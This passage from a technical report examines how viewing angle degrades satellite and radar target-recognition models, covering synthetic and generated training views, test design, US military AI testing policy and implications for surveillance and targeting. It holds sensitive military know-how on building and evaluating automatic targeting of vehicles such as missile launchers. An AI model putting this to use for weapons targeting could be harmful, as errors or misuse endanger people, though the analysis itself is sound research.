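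*RarePlanes* concludes that training on a blend of 90% synthetic and 10% real images nearly matches training on 100% real images. That may be right, but nobody trained a detector on the 10% of real images alone for comparison. Aircraft on an open apron are fairly easy to find, so the small real set might account for most of the performance. The rendered views also span 5° to 30° off-nadir, almost the same range as the real ones, so the experiment measures the difference between rendered and real images but does not test detection at new angles.

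### Rendering radar images

A radar renderer has to simulate echoes that bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Researchers usually test whether it does this well enough with SAMPLE, a set of about 1,300 pairs of real and simulated images of ten vehicles, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. One group's system, trained only on the simulated images, identified almost 95% of the real ones.

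That figure comes from a favourable test. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), SAMPLE's builders used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to match the simulated images to them, which would seldom be possible with an adversary's equipment. All the azimuths lie between 10° and 80°, so the set leaves out views from straight ahead and directly from the side, where large flat panels face the radar. The backgrounds match less well. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulated ground is a uniform rough surface whose grain and brightness differ noticeably from real ground. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from almost 95% to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

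Their own experiment is closer to what a military user would face. They downloaded one ready-made 3D model for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles and did not adjust it to fit the real images. Their simulator, Salsa, rendered each vehicle every 0.5° of azimuth at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18°. It produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. During training they randomly varied the resolution, the background, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position. The resulting recognition models identified about 86% of real images taken at a depression angle of 15°.

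Networks trained on real images score about 99% on that test, and almost as high when most of the ground is cropped out. The difference therefore probably comes mainly from the 3D models and the simulator's simplified physics.

The ground strongly affected accuracy. Camus and colleagues got 78% when they left out the echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, 79% with a perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with nine kinds of rough ground. Because a developer would not know in advance which roughness is right, the researchers also trained on all nine at once. This gave 86.5%, as good as the best single ground, and averaging five such models gave 87%.

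Salsa is fast enough that computing time is no longer the obstacle. It could render 514,000 radar views of the truck in the earlier example, enough for a fine sampling of 257 azimuths and ten elevations in 200 settings, in under three hours. But someone still has to build the scenes, and Camus and colleagues list turning turrets, removable fuel tanks and nearby trees as future work. Their test angle was only 1° outside the rendered range, so the result does not show whether images rendered at 45° or 60° would be equally realistic, since layover and the strongest reflections are different at those angles.

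*Automating Radar Target Recognition with Simulated Data*, from the consulting firm Booz Allen, describes combining 120 simulated images per vehicle, one every 3°, with real images from MSTAR. The firm reports more than 90% accuracy on five vehicles. It gives no result for the real images alone, so readers can't tell from its account what the simulated images added.

### Generating images with a learned model

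Generators that learn from real images can reproduce a sensor's texture better than a renderer does, but geometry is not built into them. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a generator with geometry from a 3D model. The software extracts a simple sketch from each real radar image of an aircraft, marking the nose, tail, wing root, wing tips and brightest reflecting points. The generator learns to turn these sketches into realistic radar images. To produce a view that nobody has collected, the software computes the sketch from a 3D model at the chosen angle and gives it to the generator.

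The test used real images of four types of small aircraft at a Chinese airport, with training images 20° apart in azimuth and test images 5° apart. Adding views generated with 3D guidance raised the F1 score for aircraft type from 93.4% to 99.8%. Adding views from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general image generator trained on the same images without that guidance, raised it to 99.5%. With gaps this small, then, correct geometry hardly mattered for identifying the aircraft type.

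The 3D-guided generator helped more on a second dataset with wider gaps between viewing angles. This dataset showed two Boeing airliners at depression angles of 30°, 50° and 70° in training and every 10° from 20° to 70° in testing. The F1 rose from 76.3% to 93.8%, compared with 83.3% for the best generator without 3D guidance. But the test images were simulated too, so the result is weaker evidence about real radar. Wu and colleagues report even larger gains in estimating the azimuth itself, from 2.5% to 95.0% on the real images. However, the classifier trained without generated images had no examples of most of the azimuths in the test.

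In optical imagery, *TerraDiT-Ω* (2026) tests how many generated satellite images to add to the training data. On DIOR, a detection dataset with 18,000 training images, the stricter of two detection scores peaked at 56.1% with one generated image per real image and fell to 55.9% with two. The looser score, AP50, was highest with two, at 78.9%. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the viewing angle.

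### New views from a few real ones

Without a 3D model, software can try to work out an object's structure from its real images. Radar makes this easier because a vehicle's image consists largely of a few bright points. *Sparse Signal Models for Data Augmentation in Deep Learning ATR* (2020) fits a small number of reflectors to the raw data behind each real image, each reflecting over a limited range of azimuths, and then computes the image from slightly different azimuths. The method is limited to changes of about 6° because the approximation gets worse beyond that.

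The researchers tried this on shrinking, evenly spread fractions of MSTAR's training images. They also trained a network whose early layers had learned from all the real images and whose last layers learned only from the fraction. Nobody could do that in practice, but it indicates how much the missing views were worth:

| Share of real images | Approximate spacing in azimuth | Error, real images only | Error with computed views | Error, early layers trained on all images |
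|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5° | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/8 | 10° | 11.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1/16 | 20° | 18.8% | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| 1/32 | 40° | 32.4% | 18.7% | 4.6% |

When real images were 5° apart, computed views recovered nearly all of the loss. At 40° apart, they recovered about half. This fits the 6° limit, because views within 6° of a real image cover at most 12° of each 40° gap. The computed set also included half-pixel shifts, but at the smallest fraction these alone cut the error only to 30.0%. Rotating the nearest image barely helped, with an error of 32.1% at the same fraction.

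Banas, Hill and colleagues, in *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, tried to fill wider gaps in viewing angle. They took 50 simulated images per vehicle, clustered around ten directions, and searched for the smallest set of reflectors that explained all 50. They then used that set to compute a new image for every degree of azimuth. A network trained on the 50 originals identified 47.7% of real MSTAR images. Mixing in the new images raised this to 55.6%, and training on the new images before the originals raised it to 57.3%. Because the method looks for the smallest set, it struggles to include reflectors that were dark in all the original images. Banas and colleagues suggest using a vehicle's left-right symmetry to guess at them.

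A neural radiance field, or NeRF, represents a scene as a network that takes in a point in space and a viewing direction and gives the point's density and brightness. Software renders an image by adding up these values along each line of sight, compares it with a real photograph and adjusts the network until the two match. The trained network can then be used to render the scene from new viewpoints. *SAR-NeRF* adapts this method to radar, with a scattering strength that depends on direction. Adding its rendered images to the small MSTAR training sets raised accuracy by 5.1 points with four real images per vehicle, 6.4 points with 12 and 0.2 points with 36. With four images, the network probably has too little data to learn the vehicle's shape, and with 36 the classifier already has enough real images. The researchers also rendered a vehicle at depression angles of 12°, 20° and 35°, but had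 no real images at those angles to check the results against.

*SAR-GS* (2025) uses Gaussian splatting, which replaces the network with many soft, semi-transparent blobs. It reconstructs the shapes and reflections of vehicles from simulated radar images.

For optical satellites, the survey *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024) describes EO-NeRF, which renders new views of a place from satellite images taken on several dates. *From Orbit to Ground* (2025) reconstructs cities from a few extremely slanted satellite images. This work mainly concerns the geometry and appearance of the result, so it does not establish how much such views would help a recognition model. The closest optical evidence on training is *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026), which uses NeRF views to train software that estimates a spacecraft's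 orientation from images when few real viewpoints are available.

These methods work better for buildings than for vehicles, because a truck that appears on one date and not on the next gives the software only one view. A burst of images from a single pass would give several views of the truck, but all from one half of the compass, as over Atlanta. The software also has to fill in any side that no image shows, and a generator that invents a plausible one may put the wrong doors on a launcher.

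### Telling the model the viewing angle

The operator usually knows the viewing angle, so a model can take it as input along with the image. Hao and colleagues did this to outline buildings in the Atlanta images. Their network first condenses an image into an 8 by 8 grid of features. A small second network turns the off-nadir angle and the ground sample distance into a list of features, which the model attaches to every cell of the grid. The rest of the network then draws the outlines from the combined grid.

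A variant brings the two numbers in at several levels of detail:

adjusted features = metadata features × W(image features) + b(image features)

W and b are learned layers, so the angle can strongly affect one part of the image without affecting another. At 54° off-nadir, the multiplied part was largest along the lower sides of buildings, where façades come into view.

The method also deals with bad labels. For every pixel, the network predicts a score and a noise level, and training adds random noise of that size to the score before measuring the error. A high noise level makes a confident mistake less costly, but it also spoils correct answers. The network therefore learns to predict high noise where the labels are unreliable, such as along the edges of leaning buildings, and those pixels influence it less. The method also estimates the model's own uncertainty from repeated runs. The pixel-based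 F1 scores show what each piece added:

| Angle and pixel size as inputs | Uncertainty modelled | Near-vertical | Oblique | Very oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both kinds | 0.775 | 0.736 | 0.635 |
| Yes, attached to the grid | Both kinds | 0.782 | 0.743 | 0.642 |
| Yes, at several levels | Both kinds | 0.776 | 0.738 | 0.642 |
| Yes, attached to the grid | None | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.634 |
| Yes, attached to the grid | Pixel noise only | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.650 |

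The metadata added about 0.007 in every band, and modelling the pixel noise added 0.016 in the most slanted one. Both gains are small compared with the drop of about 0.14 between the first band and the last. One likely reason the metadata helped so little is that a slanted image already shows its slant. Ding's experiments, in which simple formulas recovered the viewing direction from existing models, are consistent with this. The network had also trained on all 27 views. If an angle were missing from training, its metadata would be a value the network had not learned to use.

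Giving a classifier the viewing angle helps more when the data don't show it. Some radars record only a range profile, a line of numbers that gives the echo strength at each distance. A 200 m ship turned 60° from the line of sight takes up about 100 m of that line, the same as a 100 m ship pointing at the radar. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, gave classifiers the angle between the target's heading and the radar. For their best type of network, this raised accuracy from 89% to 95% on profiles made from MSTAR, and from 74% to 79% on 93 individual ships. With an angle estimated from each ship's movements, accuracy on the ships was 76–77%, so the estimate gave about half of the gain.

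All these tests used angles that also occurred in training. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) builds the depression angle into a radar network with the aim of recognising targets at varying angles.

Supplying the viewing angle as an input also carries a risk, because a network may use it as a clue to an object's identity. Brient and colleagues suspect this happened with one of their ship datasets, in which some ships appeared mostly at certain angles. Shaya's partly filled library produced a similar effect without any angle input, and supplying the angle might strengthen it.

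### Combining several looks

Two images taken from different sides can show more than either one alone. A truck parked behind a building is hidden in an image taken at 50° from one side but visible in one taken from the other, and training cannot help a model find it in the first image.

Combining looks also averages out mistakes, provided that the looks make different ones. Suppose each look at a vehicle gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the software is right if more than half of its looks are. If the errors are independent, accuracy climbs steadily with the number of looks. Now suppose that 20% of the vehicles stand under nets that defeat every look, and that each look at the others is right 87.5% of the time. A single look is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), but the gain soon stops:

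| Looks | Independent errors | 20% of vehicles defeat every look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |

With three looks the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart, so someone running a small trial could easily conclude that more looks will keep helping. A vehicle type missing from the training set causes errors that are shared between looks, as the net does. Looks from nearly the same angle also share errors, so an image from a second azimuth helps more than another image from the first.

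Brient and colleagues tested models that recognize ships from sequences of range profiles. On the 93 ships, their best sequence model reached 91% when given the angles, compared with 79% for a single profile. Without the angles, it reached only 80%. In the dataset where angle may have been a shortcut, sequence models without angles did no better than a single profile, or did much worse. The gains might be smaller at sea, because the researchers built each sequence from profiles spread over time, and successive profiles of a ship at sea are more alike.

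With satellite images, the practical difficulty is knowing that two images show the same vehicle. This is easy when both come from the same five-minute pass and much harder when they are taken a day apart.

### Large pretraining

A model that has already learned from many images needs fewer labelled ones, and it may have seen similar views before. *ATRNet-STAR* allows a fairly direct test for radar, because it includes HiViT, a network design, and SARATR-X, which is the same design after pretraining on radar images. The angle tests trained every model at a depression angle of 15°, or on azimuths from 0° to 60°:

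| Model | Basic test | 30° | 45° | 60° | Other azimuths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiViT | 86.8% | 47.3% | 32.0% | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 20.5% | 26.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 21.3% | 21.1% |

Radar pretraining added 11 points at 30° and 5.5 at 60°. But it also added almost 10 points in the basic test, where every angle is familiar, so it seems to have improved the model generally without making it much less sensitive to angle. ConvNeXt, pretrained on ordinary photographs, did better at all three new depression angles but worse at new azimuths. *ATRNet-STAR* reports finding no good method for handling changes of angle or scene.

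The newer *SARATR-X-v2* by Li and colleagues was pretrained on about 320,000 radar images from 17 datasets. Its largest gain is in learning from few labels. With one labelled image per MSTAR vehicle, predicting structures instead of raw pixels raised accuracy from 71.7% to 93.4%. Each labelled image shows a vehicle from only one side, but the pretraining data include over 12,000 MSTAR images and 68,091 from ATRNet-STAR. The second figure is exactly the size of ATRNet-STAR's basic training set, which covers all four depression angles. The model had therefore already been trained on unlabelled images of such vehicles from most sides, so the gain doesn't show that it tolerates new angles. This kind of pretraining is useful to anyone who has unlabelled images of a target, but it can't help with a launcher that nobody has photographed from the left. A test on "new" ATRNet-STAR angles would also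 not be new to this model.

General vision models also depend on the viewpoints in their training data. Michalkiewicz and colleagues cite Omniview, an earlier study in which the robustness of vision-language models varied considerably with those viewpoints. A model that tolerates one image defect may not tolerate several together. In the satellite tests of Faruk and colleagues, a chain of defects lowered performance by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst defect in the chain did alone.

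### Missing views or harder images

The remedies differ in which of the two causes they can reach:

| Remedy | Missing views | Images that are harder in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| More real views | Helps near the angles added | Helps little |
| Rendered or generated images | Helps if the 3D model is good | No evidence of help |
| New views from a few real ones | Helps close to a real view | Can't restore hidden parts |
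| Angle as an input | Untested on missing angles | Small gain |
| Several looks | Helps if one look is at a familiar angle | Helps most, by showing hidden parts |
| Large pretraining | Helps if similar views were in the data | Improves accuracy generally |

Even with perfect training coverage of viewing angles, more than half of the loss in performance on very oblique images of buildings would remain. Recovering much of that would require better labels, such as those Hao and colleagues redrew, and a second image taken from a different side.

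The balance is quite different for vehicles in radar images, where missing views account for most of the loss. Shaya's model scored 88% at its training angle of 15° and 22% at 60°, while a model trained at 60° scored 83% there. Calculated as for Atlanta, harder images account for about 5 of the 66 points lost and missing views for about 60. The 83% is somewhat too high, because the test images probably had near-copies in training, but only a much larger error would reverse the result. Radar developers therefore have more to gain from rendering. That gain depends mainly on how closely rendered echoes match real ones at steep angles, which Camus and colleagues' test at 15° did not measure.

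## How to test a system for the views it will meet

A developer who adds new or rendered views to a training set needs to know whether accuracy rose at the angles where it was low. An average over all test images usually can't show this.

### What an average hides

Suppose a vehicle classifier is right on 95% of near-vertical images and 40% of oblique ones, and 90% of the test images are near-vertical. Its average accuracy is

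0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

If half of the images in use are oblique, the same model's accuracy drops to 67.5%. In an emergency, when operators take whatever angle they can get, accuracy could be close to 40%.

A reader can't tell from the 89.5% average how well the model handles oblique images. The model would get the same average if it got every oblique image wrong and 99.4% of the near-vertical ones right, or every oblique image right and 88.3% of the near-vertical ones. The average can even rise while accuracy on oblique images falls. A new version that scored 97% on near-vertical images and 24% on oblique ones would average 89.7%.

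With separate figures for each group, users can work out the accuracy for their own mix of images:

accuracy in use = sum over groups of (share of images in use × accuracy in the group)

This works only if the images in each group are similar in the test and in use. If the "oblique" group in the test contains mostly 27° images, its results are a poor guide to accuracy for a user whose oblique images are mostly at 45°.

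### Listing the conditions of use

The list of conditions should come from the planned use, and much of it can be calculated before anyone collects an image. The satellite's tilt limit gives the largest off-nadir angle, and the site's latitude and the time of the pass give the sun's position. For software that names five types of vehicle, a tester might divide the conditions like this:

| Condition | Ranges | Number |
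|---|---|---|
| Off-nadir angle | Up to 25°, 25–40°, over 40° | 3 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the camera | Front, rear, left, right | 4 |
| Sun | On the camera's side, on the opposite side | 2 |
| Place | Open ground, built-up area | 2 |
| Vehicle | Five types | 5 |

That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 groups. Some will have no test images. The tester should list these as untested, so that operators know the accuracy figures don't apply to those groups.

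The US Air Force released a test framework of this kind for radar in 2003. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes ten "missions" of 120 MSTAR images, each with its own set of vehicles, background, look-alike objects and share of targets. The software scores each mission separately. Some missions differ from a baseline in only one way, such as harder backgrounds, which makes it easier to find the cause of a lower score.

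All ten missions use depression angles of 15–17°, so none tests a large change in viewing angle. They also leave out vehicles with turned turrets or open hatches, because the public MSTAR images show these only at 30° and 45°. Those images therefore can't show how a turned turret affects recognition at 15°.

### Dividing the results

A test needs to report accuracy for each combination of viewing angle and vehicle type. Suppose the five types are equally common and 10% of the images of each are oblique. If the model gets every oblique image of a launcher wrong but is right 95% of the time on every other combination, its accuracy is 93% overall, 85.5% on launchers and 76% on oblique images. Readers who saw only the separate figures for angle and type couldn't tell that the model fails completely on one combination.

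Within each group, the tester should sort images by the true vehicle type, because sorting by the model's answers would count a launcher that the model calls a truck as an error on trucks. A confusion matrix, a table of true types against the model's answers, shows which types the model mistakes for which others. For detection, the tester also needs the share of objects found and the number of false alarms, and should check calibration for each group.

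Groups also need similar contents for a fair comparison. In ATRNet-STAR, for instance, the woodland images include only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so a gap between woodland and city scores may come partly from the difference in vehicle types.

### Keeping near-copies apart

A model can do well on a test image by remembering a training image that is almost the same. If a collection has m near-identical images of each view, and a random split puts a share t of all images in the training set, the chance that a test image has at least one near-copy in training is

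1 − (1 − t)^(m − 1)

According to Shaya, the basic test of ATRNet-STAR uses a random 70/30 split. If the split treats the four polarizations of a view as separate images, about 97% of the test images have a near-copy in the training set.

Suppose a model is right on 98% of near-copies of its training images and 60% of new images. If near-copies make up 97% of the test, the model scores about 97%, but a user who applies it to a new place gets 60%.

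The tester can prevent this by assigning each object, place and satellite pass, with all its images, to either the training set or the test set. This is rarely possible with MSTAR. In Wise and colleagues' inventory, eight of the ten vehicle types in the standard test have only one individual vehicle, while 11 of the collection's 23 objects are T-72 tanks. The training and test images of bulldozers show the same bulldozer, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would recognise another one.

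Information can also leak in less obvious ways:

- A model may have learned from the test images during pretraining, as SARATR-X-v2 probably did with some of the ATRNet-STAR images.
- An image file may record the place and time, which can give away the answer. AdaptSAPS removes information that would be unavailable in real use, and its rules forbid using what remains to look up the conditions of the original collection.
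- Developers who test many versions on the same images will tend to pick one that happens to suit those images. Shaya used each test set only once. AdaptSAPS consists entirely of public images, so it can't serve as a secret final exam.

Testing a system fully takes more than one data split. Testing familiar vehicle types at a new angle measures sensitivity to viewpoint, while testing new individual vehicles at a familiar angle measures how well the system recognizes vehicles it hasn't seen. If two conditions change at once, as the sensor and angle did in the Air Force test, the tester can't separate their effects. Shaya recommends publishing the angle gap next to any accuracy figure, along with scores for the background alone and the vehicle alone.

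### How many images a group needs

To estimate an accuracy p to within d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 images per group. The 240 groups need about 33,000. Labelling one object in each image would take about 130 hours at the 14 seconds per object that Yang and colleagues estimated for their dataset. It would be much harder to find 138 images of a launcher seen from the left, at more than 40° off-nadir, in a built-up area and with the sun on the far side.

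A test needs less precision for groups of images on which the system performs poorly. Measuring an accuracy of 40% to within 5 points takes 369 images, but 40 images are enough to place it between about 25% and 55%, which rules out an accuracy of 90%.

The formula assumes that every image is separate evidence, which is untrue of ten images of one truck. If each vehicle appears m times and r is the correlation between results on the same vehicle, then

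effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten images per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, 138 images give only as much information as 25 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 12. The basic test of ATRNet-STAR has 29,284 images, or 183 for each combination of vehicle type and depression angle, but many of them repeat a view in another polarization. Dividing them further by the four sides of the vehicle would leave about 46 per group.

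### Testing in stages

A tester doesn't have to fix the number of images in advance. In the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester checks images one at a time and stops once the answer is clear. To tell an acceptable accuracy of 90% from an unacceptable 80%, with a 5% risk of error either way, each right answer subtracts 0.12 from a running total and each wrong one adds 0.69. The group passes if the total reaches −2.94 and fails if it reaches +2.94. Twenty-five right answers in a row are enough to pass, and five wrong ones are enough to fail. The average number of images needed depends on the true accuracy:

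| True accuracy | Images needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 |
| 80% | 65 |
| 85% | 110 |
| 90% | 75 |
| 95% | 40 |

A fixed test with the same error risks needs about 130 images per group, or about 31,000 for all 240 groups. The sequential test would use about 18,000 if every group were 90% accurate. Most of the savings come from groups that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the test identifies very bad groups almost immediately. However, it gives only a rough estimate of accuracy along with its verdict. The images must also be in random order, because ten near-copies at the start could decide the result.

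### Pooling and simulation

Pooling estimates accuracy for a group with few images by also using results from similar groups. A simple statistical model might assume that angle, side, light, place and vehicle type each raise or lower accuracy by a fixed amount, which leaves 12 numbers to estimate instead of 240. But under that assumption no combination can be worse than its separate effects add up to, so the model would miss the system's failure to recognize launchers only in oblique images.

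A common compromise is to average a group's score with the model's prediction, giving the score more weight when the group has more images. With equal weights, a group that scored 40% where the model predicted 85% gets an estimate of 62.5%. That may be a sensible guess for a group with a handful of images, but it makes a real failure look much milder, so the tester should publish the raw score too.

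Another option is to test every pair of conditions, an idea from combinatorial coverage. Side and vehicle type have the most pairs, 4 × 5 = 20, so 138 images per pair require at least 2,760 images. That is a twelfth of the number needed to test every full combination, but it can miss failures that depend on three conditions.

Simulation can fill groups for which no real images exist. Dudgeon (1998) makes this point in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as part of a larger argument about what tests can show. The report warns that running recognition software over large sets of images may give little insight into situations that those images don't include. Adding more images from the same angles makes the scores for those angles more precise but doesn't show how the system performs at other angles.

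Simulated tests can include any angle, but the simulated images may not match real ones. A tester can check this by comparing the system's scores on real and simulated images in the angle groups that have both. Agreement at 15° would still be weak evidence of agreement at 60°. The safest use of simulation is probably to decide which groups to test with a limited number of real images.

### Reporting the worst groups

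A report should list the weakest groups with their sample sizes and margins of error. The lowest score can mislead, because chance alone will make one of many groups look bad. If a model were exactly 90% accurate in all 240 groups, the worst score would typically be about 82% with 138 images per group, and 65–70% with only 20. The sequential test has the same problem, since with a 5% risk of error, up to about 12 of 240 sound groups would fail.

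Testing the weakest groups again on new images separates real weaknesses from chance results. In the earlier example, the system would again score close to 40% on the oblique images.

### What official bodies require

As of late 2026, none of the main public requirements for military AI seems to include reporting accuracy separately for each viewing condition. The most detailed, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and tests to confirm that any AI in them is "robust according to design requirements".

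The wording of a programme's requirements therefore matters a lot. Testers have to divide the results by angle if the programme requires 90% accuracy at every off-nadir angle up to 45°. If it requires 90% accuracy without specifying angles, the classifier from the earlier example comes within half a point of passing.

Other parts of the directive could apply to a change in viewing angle. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, both before development and again before use. Before use, those officials must also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data and the way people use the system. A substantial change in the intended environment or targets requires a new review. A new viewing angle might count as such a change, but the directive doesn't mention angles. The directive also applies only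 to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that just labels satellite images for analysts. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department does not comment on reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't see how officials apply these rules.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished it. Some of the testing methods may stay secret.

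The memorandum's definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than the directive, and a tester could demonstrate such performance only under unfamiliar conditions, such as viewing angles missing from the training set. The memorandum does not specify which conditions to use. Congress may add rules, but it is uncertain whether the Senate's draft will become law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

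The Pentagon also has few people to do this work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps projects follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

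Weapons testing in general has similar gaps. The Pentagon's independent test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In an earlier review, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies only partly followed leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a system).

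The Pentagon plans to rely heavily on results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. These results come from real conditions, but only from those that happened to occur. Units would also have to record the sensor's angle with each result before anyone could sort the results by viewing angle.

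The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, is probably best placed to require this for such images. Its pilot scheme for accrediting image-recognition models aims to set a government standard for judging their reliability, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Accreditation evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models, according to the agency's announcement (NGA, 2024). By 2026, the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The 2024 announcement gives no criteria for angle, light or place, though an accreditor who examines test procedures could easily ask for them.

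NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI, like the Pentagon's ethical principles, call for testing within well-defined uses, and they are no more specific about viewing conditions.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including the United Kingdom, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the weapons it covers. Neither text prescribes test data. Since a weapon may be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, a reviewer would have good reason to ask whether the weapon can tell a launcher from a bus as reliably at a viewing angle of 45° as at 10°.

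Reviewers may have little time to ask questions about a system. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also barred repeat safety reviews of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and required approving officials to use test results from other services. Hegseth later reissued the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. The memo does not cover satellite image recognition. If the Pentagon took the same approach there, a service that inherited only an average accuracy of 89.5% could not tell whether its own viewing angle was a material change.

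## What this means for surveillance and targeting

People who use recognition software in their work see a list of detections but rarely the model's test results. The share of those detections that are correct depends on how rare the objects are as well as how good the model is.

### Searching a large area

Suppose software searches a region for missile launchers. The images contain a million candidate objects, such as trucks, containers and sheds, and 100 of them are launchers. From a familiar angle, the software finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of everything else. From an unfamiliar angle, it finds 50% and raises a false alarm on 0.5%:

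| | Familiar angle | Unfamiliar angle |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 50 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Share of detections that are right | 8% | 1% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, but false alarms far outnumber correct detections because there are 10,000 other objects for every launcher. At the familiar angle, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009% for half of the detections to be correct.

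The change matters much more to the analysts who check the list. If they can check 1,000 detections a day, in random order, they find about 83 launchers on the first day at the familiar angle and about ten at the unfamiliar one. Starting with the detections that have the highest confidence scores would help, but perhaps less than usual. When Lehmann and colleagues added simulated cloud to satellite images, confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A stricter confidence threshold would shorten the list but miss more launchers.

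When the list for a region is five times as long as usual, analysts can at least see that something is wrong. If the new angle lowered only the share of launchers found, the list would shrink from about 1,090 detections to 1,050, and nobody would notice the problem.

An empty result needs similar caution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one launcher is in a valley, and the software reports nothing. The chance drops to 9% if the software would find the launcher 90% of the time, but only to 33% if it would find it half the time.

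### Watching a known site

Much satellite surveillance covers places that analysts already know. Maxar (2025) announced a contract with NGA, the US satellite-imagery agency, to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many specified locations, so the agency can count them and spot trends. Taylor (2025) reports in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* that the results are due within hours of each image.

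False alarms are a much smaller problem here because the objects are less rare. If a base holds 100 vehicles and ten are launchers, the software from the earlier example finds five of the launchers at the unfamiliar angle and raises a false alarm in fewer than half of such searches. More than 90% of its detections are right, compared with 1% in the regional search with the same model and angle.

If a model detects nine launchers on Monday from a familiar angle and five on Wednesday from an unfamiliar one, an analyst might conclude that four have left when the model has missed them. The analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing counts only between images taken from similar angles, or by ordering another image before reporting a change. When the site is fixed and there is no emergency, getting another image takes a day or two and costs some money.

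### The first image after a disaster

Relief workers often can't wait for an image from a better angle. The image of San Juan taken after Hurricane Maria was 51.9° off-nadir, which is in the range where scores on the Atlanta images were lowest for both roads and buildings.

Viewing angle causes another problem for damage maps, which software usually makes by comparing images from before and after the event. From a satellite 770 km up, at a viewing angle of 51.9°, the roof of a 6 m high house appears shifted by about 11 m, almost the width of a typical house. If the earlier image is near-vertical, the software could report a house as missing when it is still standing. An earlier image taken at a similar angle would reduce this error, but archives contain few such images.

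A very oblique first image can still show which districts need a closer look. It is better to wait to count destroyed houses until an image taken from closer to overhead arrives or people have checked a sample by eye.

### Opponents who adapt

Opponents can exploit a gap in the training data by changing how their equipment looks, even if they don't know which images the developer used. Anything that makes an object look unlike an ordinary example of its type may be enough, so test accuracy on undisguised vehicles tends to overstate accuracy in a war.

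Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He was speaking from experience with drones, which capture far more detail than satellites, and gave no test data. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, where equipment is in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a person.

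### Where image recognition sits in Maven

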